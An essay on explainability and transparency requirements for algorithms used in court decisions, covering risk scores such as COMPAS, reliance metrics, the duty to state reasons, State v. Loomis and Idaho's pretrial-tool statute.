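# Explainability and Transparency Requirements for Algorithms Used in Court Decisions, and Whether They Reduce Undue Influence

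## Algorithms in court decisions, and when their influence is undue

Courts in many countries now use software when deciding cases. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may have a computed estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. A clerk processing debt claims may use a program that lists those lacking a required document, and a judge preparing for a hearing may read a memo drafted by a language model. Such software is a judicial decision-support system, which gives a judge or court staff a score, a recommendation or a draft, while the human formally makes the decision.

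Laws and court policies require such systems to be transparent. Supporters hope that explaining how the software reached its output will help parties contest decisions and help judges reject the output when it is wrong. Either can happen without the other. A judge might adopt a risk score without examining it, yet give the defendant a full account of it and so good grounds for an appeal. Or a judge might reject a bad score for good reasons while the defendant never learns that the score existed.

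### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or be arrested again, based on a few recorded facts such as age, current charges and criminal history. Instruments that produce these scores include the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial and which relies on nine factors, and COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Equivant. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on these instruments, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most of them appear to use older statistical methods. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could identify was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

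A checker takes the papers in a case and produces a finding on each legal requirement they must meet. The Default Assistant, which Stanford researchers developed with the Los Angeles Superior Court, reviews requests for default judgments in debt cases, where the defendant never answered the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge et al., 2026) describes how it checks seven requirements and attaches to each recommendation citations that open the original page of the case file. As of August 2026, the team was still piloting and evaluating it, according to Stanford University (2026). The court sends as many as 30,000 such requests a year to staff for manual review, and defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases in California, according to *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), from the same Stanford group. When a defendant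 doesn't respond, there is no opposing lawyer to catch errors that both the checker and the clerk miss.

A language model takes in documents and instructions and produces prose, such as a summary, a research memo or a draft. Learned Hand, a company that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what it presents as an AI clerk, has a pilot in the Los Angeles court. LAist reports that in Riverside County, attorneys for the civil and probate judges use the software mainly to draft research memos. The judges there receive its text through an attorney, who may or may not have rewritten it.

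How people can discover a mistake depends largely on the kind of output. A clerk who doubts the Default Assistant can check the page it cites. A judge who doubts a risk score has no such source to check, because the score concerns something that has not happened yet, and if the judge detains the defendant, nobody will find out whether he would have returned to court. A reader can check each case a memo cites, but cannot tell from the memo alone whether it omits a precedent.

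### Transparency and explanation

Transparency is access to facts about a system: that a court used it, its inputs, its method and code, how its makers tested it, and how often it errs. Much of this information concerns the system in general and doesn't explain any single output. For instance, according to LAist, Learned Hand says it tests its product for bias and accuracy but has not yet published the results. Publishing them would make the tool more transparent but would not explain the content of any particular memo.

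An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation from inputs to output. The standard example is a short list of factors with whole-number points that the reader adds up. A company can still keep an interpretable model secret. COMPAS may be an example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that its supplier, Equivant, provides limited documentation, yet researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a weighted sum. If the researchers are right, defendants can't follow the calculation mainly because Equivant hasn't fully disclosed it.

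When a model is too complex to follow, or nobody outside the company may see it, the supplier can offer a post-hoc explanation. A separate procedure produces this account after the model has given its output, without anyone reading the model itself. Two common forms are feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output ("prior arrests contributed most"), and counterfactual explanation, which gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output ("with one fewer missed court date, the category would have been medium"). Because the account comes from a separate procedure, it can misdescribe the model's calculation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, and an explanation can be unfaithful even when the output is correct.

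### When influence becomes undue

Courts adopt algorithms to change some of their judges' decisions, so influence alone is not a problem. There is a decent case for this influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges see things that no database records, such as expressions of remorse, but that fatigue and a defendant's demeanour can also sway them. A formula cannot take account of that remorse, but it gives the same result for the same recorded facts at any time of day. Even a highly accurate tool may have little practical effect if judges routinely disregard it.

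In contract and probate law, "undue influence" means pressure that overbears a person's free choice. A different working definition is needed for decision-support systems. Their influence is undue when a judge follows wrong advice, uses an output to settle a question it does not answer, or omits from the stated reasons an output that helped produce the decision.

The "wrong advice" part of this definition is simple to apply to a checker, because the required document is either in the file or not. It is harder to apply to a risk score. If the formula gives a defendant a 35% chance of rearrest and he is not rearrested, that does not show the 35% was wrong. The score becomes advice only when someone sets a threshold and labels everyone above it "high risk", and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist that where to set it is a normative choice, not an empirical one. For counting errors, such advice is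 wrong when the label and the later event disagree. It is also wrong, in a more ordinary sense, when someone has entered the wrong criminal record.

Errors of the first sort are common. Researchers often grade risk instruments by the area under the curve, which measures how well a tool separates people who later miss court or reoffend from those who do not, whatever cutoff the court uses. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that six pretrial instruments, including PSA and COMPAS, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Tools in this range do better than chance but still label many people wrongly.

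Psychologists describe two biases that lead people to follow wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other available information, as when a clerk sees no flag and does not open the file. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to stay close to a number or proposal seen beforehand, and it can affect even someone who does check. A judge who reads "8 out of 10" and then studies the whole file may still settle closer to 8 than she would have without the number. More information about the tool might help the clerk, but it is less obvious why it would help the judge, who has already read the whole file.

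A mismatch between a tool's output and the question before the court can arise even when the tool is perfectly accurate. Suppose a score correctly estimates the chance of rearrest and a judge uses it to set the length of a prison sentence. Sentencing also involves retribution and deterrence, and a prediction of rearrest measures neither how blameworthy the offender is nor how far the sentence will discourage others. The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with a problem of this kind in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the sentencing judge had seen a COMPAS score. Because confining dangerous people is a recognised aim of punishment, a judge can properly use the score for the part of the sentence that aims at prevention. Its influence becomes undue when the judge starts to treat it as a measure of how much punishment the offender deserves.

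Even correct advice on the right question can exert undue influence if nobody outside chambers knows about it. Judges have a legal duty to state reasons for their decisions so that parties and higher courts can examine them, but a party cannot challenge a score or memo that the judgment never mentions. This is a current concern in California, where judges are testing an AI assistant without telling litigants when it reviews their cases, according to the headline of HSJ Chronicle's *California Judges Test AI Court Assistant Without Telling Litigants*. A litigant whose outcome was changed by the software would have no way to find out, though the secrecy does not prove that any outcome was changed. The title of a talk by Hendrickx (2024), *Rethinking the judicial duty to state reasons in the age of automation?*, suggests that legal scholars have begun to ask whether the duty itself needs revision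 for such cases.

### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

Of these three faults, experimenters have mostly studied people following wrong advice, and they took some time to find a good way to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were, eight how often people agreed with the tool, and eight how often they switched their answer after seeing its advice. None of these measures is enough on its own to tell whether people followed the advice when they should have.

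Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures this by having each participant decide first alone and then again after seeing the advice, and then computing two shares.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
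- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both shares run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each. The gap between the second share and 1 measures over-reliance in the strict sense, which is following wrong advice in a case the person would have decided correctly alone.

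Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice. If a judge already thinks "detain", the tool also recommends it and she detains, no observer can tell whether she relied on the tool or on her own judgment. Older studies counted every final decision that matched wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake unaided. In court the distinction also matters morally, because it separates defendants whom the tool harmed from those whom the judge would have wronged anyway. However, a tool that agrees with a judge's mistake may stop her from reconsidering it, and these two measures cannot detect that effect.

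### One hundred cases

An invented example of 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, shows what the measures add. The judge and the tool are both right in 55 cases, only the judge in 15, only the tool in 20, and neither in 10. Alone, the judge would get 70 right and the tool 75. They disagree in 35 cases. In this example, the judge never changes her answer when the tool agrees with it.

Suppose first that she follows the tool in 60% of the conflicts, whether or not it is right. She then corrects 12 of her 20 errors. The tool also misleads her into abandoning 9 of the 15 answers she had right, and she keeps the other 6. In total, she makes 55 + 12 + 6 = 73 right decisions.

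Now suppose the court adds an explanation to each output. The explanation might simply make the tool more convincing, so that the judge follows it in 80% of the cases where they disagree, whether it is right or wrong. Or it might help her tell good advice from bad, so that when they disagree she follows the tool 80% of the time if it is right and only 40% if it is wrong.

| | No explanation | Explanation that persuades | Explanation that helps her discriminate |
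|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors corrected (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Judge misled (of 15) | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Final decisions that match the tool (of 100) | 86 | 93 | 87 |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% | 60% |

An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would report that the persuasive explanation helped a little, from 73 to 74, and would miss that it raised the number of misled decisions by a third. If *a* is the rate at which she follows right advice that conflicts with her own judgment, and *b* the rate at which she follows wrong advice that does, she gets 70 + 20*a* − 15*b* cases right and the tool misleads her in 15*b*. When *a* and *b* are equal, she gets 70 + 5*a* right, so simply obeying the tool more often raises her accuracy until it reaches the tool's own 75, where the tool misleads her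 in all 15 cases it could. To get more than 75 right, she has to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also make the point formally that accuracy can rise solely because people follow more recommendations.

Agreement rates mislead in the other direction. The explanation that helps her discriminate moves agreement only from 86 to 87, so an evaluator with only that figure would conclude that it did nothing, though it removed 7 of 27 errors. With an agreement rate of 86, she could make anywhere from 61 to 89 right decisions in this example, depending on which 21 conflicts she concedes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a tool is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, but their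 accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. So neither the agreement rate nor overall accuracy can reveal undue influence, even of the simplest kind.

If all errors are equally serious, a court should perhaps prefer 74 correct decisions to 73. But the totals don't show that 4 more people benefit from the tool while 3 more receive a wrong decision that the judge alone would have got right. Comparing totals also means counting the detention of a person who would have returned as equal to the release of a person who absconds. A court may decide to accept this trade, but it cannot make that decision if it sees only the total.

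In some experiments, explanations seemed to help people recognize right advice, and in others they seemed to persuade people to follow the tool whether or not it was right. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews with a tool whose advice was wrong for half of the reviews. For half of the participants, the tool also highlighted the words that had weighed most in its prediction. Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice after a wrong first answer) was 29.59% without the highlighting and 38.87% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance (keeping a right first answer despite wrong advice) was 71.87% without it and 69.45% with it, a difference that could be chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the change from first to revised answer did: accuracy fell by 1.56 percentage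 points without the highlighting and rose by 2.45 points with it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results that looked closer to persuasion for explanations that included examples. Participants who saw them adopted right advice more often than participants with feature-based explanations, and kept their own right answers less often than participants with no explanation, although the margins of error were wide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices and showed some of them separately what the tool had inferred from the photographs and from the specifications. People followed the tool more when the two matched, although it was right 75% of the time whether they matched or not.

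Tasks involving hotel reviews and used cars differ greatly from a bail hearing, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Applying the measures to courts raises two further difficulties. First, both shares require a known right answer. For defendants whom the judge released, whether they missed a court date provides one, but there is seldom an agreed answer to whether an award of damages was appropriate. Second, both shares require a record of what the judge would have decided alone. In ordinary practice there is none, because the score is already in the file when she opens it. An experimenter can make her commit to an answer before she sees the score, but this changes the situation under study because, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn, she may then anchor on her own answer instead of the tool's.

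## What an explanation must let judges and parties do

A judge and a defendant use the same risk score for different purposes. The judge has to decide how much weight to give it, perhaps within a few minutes, while the defendant, or more often his lawyer, has to find out whether something went wrong and get it fixed. An explanation is useful if it lets them do these things, so the simplest way to work out what it should contain is to list their tasks.

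A hypothetical pretrial score adds one point for each court date the defendant has missed (up to three), and one point each for a pending charge, a previous conviction and being under 25. The court labels anyone with 4 points or more "high risk". A 23-year-old with two missed dates, a pending charge and no convictions gets 4, but he missed one of those dates because he was in jail in another county.

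| Who | Task | Information needed in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Know what the score predicts, and over what period | "Missing any court date within six months of release" |
| Judge | Know which inputs it used | Two missed dates, one pending charge, no convictions, age 23 |
| Judge | Follow how the inputs produced the output | 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4 |
| Judge | Know how often it errs on similar cases | Of every 100 released defendants with 4 points, 35 missed a date and 65 did not |
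| Judge | Know what it cannot see | Why someone missed a date, and anything on file in another county |
| Judge | Know when to set it aside | An instruction to disregard the score while an entry is in dispute |
| Party | Learn that the court used it | A notice before the hearing with the tool's name, its version and the score |
| Party | Check personal inputs | The date and case number of each missed appearance |
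| Party | Have the output recalculated after a correction | The new total: 3 points, no longer "high risk" |
| Party | Challenge the method through an expert | The study that tested the formula, with its data |
| Party | Appeal | A sentence in the decision on the weight the judge gave the score |

The judge's six items would fit on one page, and they can change how she reads the label "high risk." In the example, 65 of every 100 people with this man's score come back, though the label sounds like a forecast that he will not.

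Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, give good reason to take the entries on inputs and blind spots seriously. They used court data from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, to build simple models of how 21 magistrates decide bail. They then read the paperwork in 100 cases that none of the good models had predicted correctly. In every case, the data were wrong or incomplete. Someone had ticked boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond, or the database lacked charges from outside the county, or the magistrate had learned something at the hearing that no field in the database records. One defendant, for example, said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A risk score computed from the same database would have the same gaps.

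Some items in the table concern the system and others concern the defendant. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, call these general and specific explanations. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, explains only how it works in general. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives specific reasons for each choice. Metikoš and van Domselaar think specific explanations help a litigant more in contesting his own case. That is plainly right when the fault is a wrong entry, but some faults show up only across many cases. If the invented formula overstates the risk for everyone under 25, one man's 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 will not look odd, and his lawyer will find the evidence only in the study that tested the formula.

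Few litigants or lawyers can audit such a study, so some scholars call the hope that disclosure will protect litigants a "transparency fallacy". This is why the table includes an expert. Experts are expensive, so someone facing a minor charge will seldom hire one, but one expert's findings about a formula apply to everyone the court scores with it. The supplier may also refuse access, citing trade secrets. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that courts may need to address access in the contract before they start working with an outside developer.

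### The duty to state reasons

Parties need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it on appeal, and courts were required to give reasons long before they used software. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring judges to give reasons, although the text does not mention them. Data-protection and AI statutes now add separate rights to explanation.

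Article 6 requires a judge to answer only the arguments that could decide the case, and how fully she must answer them depends on the kind of decision. In some situations she may simply endorse a lower court's reasoning. If a convicted person attended every hearing and heard the essential arguments, the court may assume that he knows the reasons even if the judgment omits them.

Lawyers distinguish between a formal and a substantive duty to give reasons. A formal duty requires a judgment to contain reasons, but the reviewing court doesn't check whether they are correct. A substantive duty, which exists in Brazil and Mexico, also requires the reasoning to be detailed and robust. The European standard is a formal minimum that individual countries may exceed.

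Suppose the judge detains the 23-year-old and writes that he has twice missed court and faces another charge, without mentioning his score of 4. Her reasons would probably satisfy a formal duty to state reasons, even if she would have released him had she never seen the score. If he knew about the score and argued at the hearing that it counted a day he had spent in jail, the judge would have to answer him, because that argument could decide the case. The duty therefore covers a score mainly when the party already knows about it, and a defendant who gets no notice may lose the benefit of everything else in the table.

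Article 6 might also require the notice. Its right to adversarial proceedings requires a court to disclose the relevant documents it holds, and a printed score seems to be such a document. But Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on what either right requires when a judge uses AI.

### Pragmatic and technical explanations

A proposal in European legal scholarship would make the duty more substantive whenever a judge relies on an algorithm. She would have to give a "pragmatic" explanation of whether, where and how far she used the system. She would state which version she used, at what stage of the work (reading the file, establishing the facts, assessing the dispute, deciding or writing), what checks she made, whether the output served as background or went into the judgment word for word, and whether it changed her first view of the case. The proposal would also require a "technical"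 explanation of the system, including its design, training data and accuracy and, where necessary, how it reached the particular output.

The proposal has considerable drawbacks, most of which its author lists. Judges have no training in describing software, and a course is unlikely to give them enough. Explanations of complex models are often approximations, so a judge could in good faith put a false account into a judgment. If the judge has to defend the tool, its supplier may escape responsibility. Long technical passages can make the reasons a party needs hard to find, and writing them takes time the software was supposed to save. In Brazil and Mexico, the substantive duty has led to frequent appeals that attack only the reasoning. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, foresaw something like this when he advised against giving reasons, because the judgment would probably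 be right but the reasons would certainly be wrong.

Most of these objections are to making judges write the technical part, which they have little need to do. A formula, its error rates and its blind spots are the same in every case, so the court can publish them once, under the supplier's name, and each judgment can refer to them. Only the judge knows how she used the score, and she can usually explain that in a sentence or two. She might write that she considered a score of 3, corrected from 4, and gave it little weight because the remaining missed date was six years ago.

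A judge may sincerely report that an algorithm's score did not change her view and be mistaken, because people do not always notice when a number has influenced them. Some scholars propose that courts rely less on explanations and more on records of the whole process, from the purchase of a system to its use. A log of when the judge opened the score and when she first drafted her decision would provide evidence that does not depend on her memory, though it would not establish what influenced her.

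### Causal explanation and legal justification

A causal explanation, such as "2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4", gives the reason a system produced an output. To detain someone, a judge needs a legal justification, which gives the grounds on which the law permits the outcome, such as "No condition of release would secure his return". The judge cannot derive that justification from the score by arithmetic.

An explanation can accurately describe how a score was calculated without justifying the decision based on it. Suppose the supplier replaces the point for age with a point for living in certain ZIP codes, because people there miss court more often, but the law does not allow a person's neighbourhood to count in a detention decision. The formula is public, the sum is correct, and the explanation faithfully reports that the defendant has 4 points, including one for his address. This does nothing to justify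 detaining him, but it gives his lawyer the information she needs to object.

A factor can be neutral on its face and still raise legal problems. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* lists ZIP code, education and credit rating among the inputs that past discrimination has often shaped. When such a factor puts a protected group at a disadvantage, many legal systems treat its use as indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. Evidence that ZIP code predicts missed court dates helps satisfy only part of that test.

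Manchanda and colleagues say that COMPAS, the instrument in *Loomis*, depends largely on a person's age and criminal history. A sentencing judge may regard an offender's youth as a reason for leniency, but youth also raises his score. A judge who sees only the total score may therefore count his youth against him without meaning to.

The reverse failure, in which the justification is valid but the cause of the decision is improper, is harder to detect. If the judge cites only the missed court dates and the pending charge, nobody reading the judgment can tell that the ZIP-code point changed the decision.

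The ZIP-code example also bears on how faithful an explanation must be. The view that Metikoš and van Domselaar call dignitarian holds that procedural rights exist so that litigants can take part in the argument as rational people. Litigants contest the reasons judges give, not their actual thought processes, so a plausible account of the software may be enough if the judge also defends her reliance on it. Others value procedure because it corrects errors. For them, an unfaithful explanation is nearly useless, since the litigant may spend his time attacking a factor that barely affected the score. The example supports this second view. If a post-hoc explanation had attributed the whole score to missed court dates, the defendant could have participated fully and with dignity while contesting the wrong factor.

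### Are judges any easier to understand?

These requirements are demanding, and perhaps stricter than any applied to judges. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as two premises and then attacks it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the complaint that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

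In support of the first premise, people often give reasons after they have decided, and these reasons need not match the process that led to the decision. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* applies this to courts, arguing that a published judgment may rationalise a decision that came from intuition or preference, and that a reader who finds the judgment clear may only think he understands the decision.

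Experimental evidence supports that last suspicion. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked 400 people recruited online to rate their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm evaluates a defendant's risk of reoffending. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. When other participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, the averages were 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm, so most of the gap disappeared.

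Bonezzi and colleagues think people project their own way of deciding onto other humans. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find this risk easy to evaluate, and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. The "easy" group overrated their understanding of the judge more than that of the algorithm. When they had to explain the process, their ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the "difficult" group, the ratings fell by 0.48 and 0.91, and the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

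The experiments show that lay people overestimate how well they understand how judges think in general. Participants did not read any judgments, so the experiments don't show how much a real judge's written reasons convey. Bonezzi and colleagues go further and conclude that demanding more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from people may harm society. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, replies that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone has to demonstrate in each field.

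A second line of evidence suggests that judges' decisions may be simpler than their reasons imply. Manchanda and colleagues report that a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton found that decision trees with only a few cues could accurately reproduce bail decisions in the United Kingdom. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction.

The Harris County study extends the same idea. It covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, after a court settlement gave magistrates more discretion. In each case, the magistrate chose either a personal bond, which releases the defendant without upfront payment, or a secured bond, which requires payment before release. Manchanda and colleagues fitted a decision tree of at most five levels to each magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions.

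The 85% figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had already removed about 18% of all cases on the grounds that no good tree could predict them. If the final trees would also have missed those cases, they would match roughly 70% of everything a typical magistrate decided. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the original cases, so a rule of always refusing would match most decisions without explaining them. A fairer measure gives equal weight to grants and refusals, and always refusing would score 50% on it. On this measure, after the exclusions, the tree for one magistrate scored 93%, while the tree for another scored only 75%. So some magistrates do decide much as a short formula would, at least in the cases that remained.

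The magistrates do not share one formula, however. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of personal bonds at random would agree 71% of the time. The 55% figure must therefore partly reflect how the researchers drew their pairs, or large differences in how often individual magistrates refuse. The study also includes rules for when magistrates disagree. For instance, the models of two magistrates predict different results in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or under. The comparison uses predictions because no two magistrates decided the same case.

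The study supports the first premise of the double-standard argument fairly well, but it also contains evidence in the judges' favour. When the models failed, the researchers often found the missing information in what the magistrates had written. For example, two defendants faced the same class of family-assault charge, but the magistrate released only one on a personal bond because the other's attack was much more severe, and the court's database had no field for severity.

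### Questioning, reasons and reversal

The better reply to the objection is that people can do more about a bad decision when a judge makes it than when a formula does. At a bail hearing, a defence lawyer can tell the judge that the defendant was in jail on the day he missed court, and the judge can ask for proof and change her mind. A formula will keep counting the missed date until someone corrects the entry. The judge must also answer any argument that could decide the case, and a higher court can reverse her decision.

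An appeal court that reviews the substance of a judge's reasons does not need access to her mind, because it checks whether the grounds she stated support the result. Even a judge who rationalises must therefore find lawful grounds that will survive review, or decide differently. Her stated reasons can limit what she decides even when they aren't her real ones. An unfaithful explanation of an algorithm's score does not limit the score, which stays the same whatever explanation is given.

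This reply has limits. As Manchanda and colleagues point out, higher courts typically defer to the judge who heard the case. A small bias across thousands of decisions may also be impossible to detect in the reasons given for any one of them. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American ranked among the 15 most important variables in predicting the decision. This does not prove that race influenced them, because race may be correlated with something missing from the data. But no defendant could have raised the issue from his own paperwork. A formula is easier to correct than a judge, and if it is public, anyone can run it on thousands of past cases to look for such a pattern.

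Algorithms may also make the choices behind a policy clearer than judges do, which *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* calls "transparency of options". Its main example is a model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on New York City bail data. In simulations, the model could cut missed court dates and rearrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing either. Figures like these help voters and legislators choose between safety and liberty, but they are of little use to someone who thinks the court relied on a wrong date in their case.

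Hill rejects the second premise for another reason. He argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe, because people have long experience of how other people go wrong. AI systems change quickly, differ with their data and goals, and may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. This argument is persuasive for a complex model, but much less so for a short points formula, which is more stable than any magistrate. The differences between the Harris County magistrates also make it hard to call human judgment uniform, at least in bail cases.

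The double-standard objection applies best where a machine would replace the judge. When software only supports the judge's decision, a secret score adds its own opacity to hers, and the defendant can inspect neither the score nor her thinking. Even if courts hold software only to the standard they apply to judges, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend, that standard requires reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar take this to mean that the judge must explain why she relied on the tool, and she can say very little if she cannot find out what the score measures or how often it is wrong.

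## What the law requires courts and suppliers to disclose

The supplier of a score largely determines whether a judge can find out what it measures, because the supplier may treat its formula as a trade secret (confidential information that gives it an advantage over competitors). American courts have dealt with this problem under the constitutional right to due process and the rules of evidence, and Idaho has passed a statute about it. The European Union relies on data protection law and its AI Act of 2024. The rules differ in who must disclose what and in how a failure to disclose affects a court's decision.

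### *Loomis* and its written warnings

The best-known judgment is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge then ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. It gave scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial risk, risk of reoffending in general and risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

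The report also included a caution that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his history on supervision. He imposed a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

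Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the court had violated his right to due process by considering COMPAS at all. He said he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe (now Equivant) kept its method secret. He also objected that the score described a group of similar people rather than him individually, and that it took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that a judge looking at the bar chart does not know whether the software compares the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

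Loomis had a strong precedent for the secrecy argument. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the trial judge had relied partly on information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis's case was different because he and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. Its 21 questions and answers included how many times police had arrested him (12) and how many times he had gone back into custody while on parole (five or more). He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

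Letting defendants see their inputs deals fairly well with wrong inputs but not with a wrong formula. If the 23-year-old in the earlier example saw only his inputs, he could spot the wrongly counted court date but could not tell that correcting it would remove the "high risk" label. Having the same copy as the judge put Loomis on an equal footing only because neither of them had the formula.

Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, neither Loomis nor the State could prove how it used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the State believed that it compared each person with others of the same sex. The court ruled against Loomis, approving the use of sex as a factor without knowing how the software used it. It accepted that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, because men reoffend more often, and it found no proof that the sentencing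 judge had relied on Loomis's sex.

Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, and the court had refused without giving a reason.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. They may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the conditions of probation. These rules seem hard to follow together, since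 a judge who refuses to divert someone because his score is high has used the score to decide whether he goes to prison.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to contain a written notice. Besides listing the limits on use, the notice should warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or determines scores;
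- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
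- its developers intended it for decisions by the Department of Corrections on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected the notice to change as new research came out. Whoever prepares the report must include the notice before sentencing, but Northpointe does not have to disclose anything.

The warnings are accurate but contain very little that a judge could use. A judge learns from them that there are questions about race, but not how large the disparity might be or how it should affect her view of the defendant. The court itself cited more specific evidence, an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS. Northpointe disputed this finding. Researchers have since run experiments to test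 whether warnings like those in *Loomis* change people's decisions.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the warnings, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote them only when it decided his appeal. The court found no violation, because the judge had said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, although he had named it among his reasons for refusing probation.

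This remedy is weak because a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and the judge is the person best placed to supply that evidence. If the judge sincerely believes that the score made no difference, the appeal will probably fail, even if that belief is mistaken. Chief Justice Roggensack added in her own opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it, though nobody could reliably tell the two apart from a sentencing transcript.

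Justice Abrahamson would also have required judges who consider a risk tool to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. Judges would then have to learn something about the tool before using it, and higher courts would have some reasoning to review. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stands.

### Idaho's ban on trade secrets

Idaho has addressed the secrecy of pretrial risk tools by statute. The governor signed the law on 28 March 2019, and it took effect that July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019). The privacy group EPIC, in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), called it the first state law specifically on the transparency of such tools. It remains in force, and the 2026 edition of the Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) lists no amendments.

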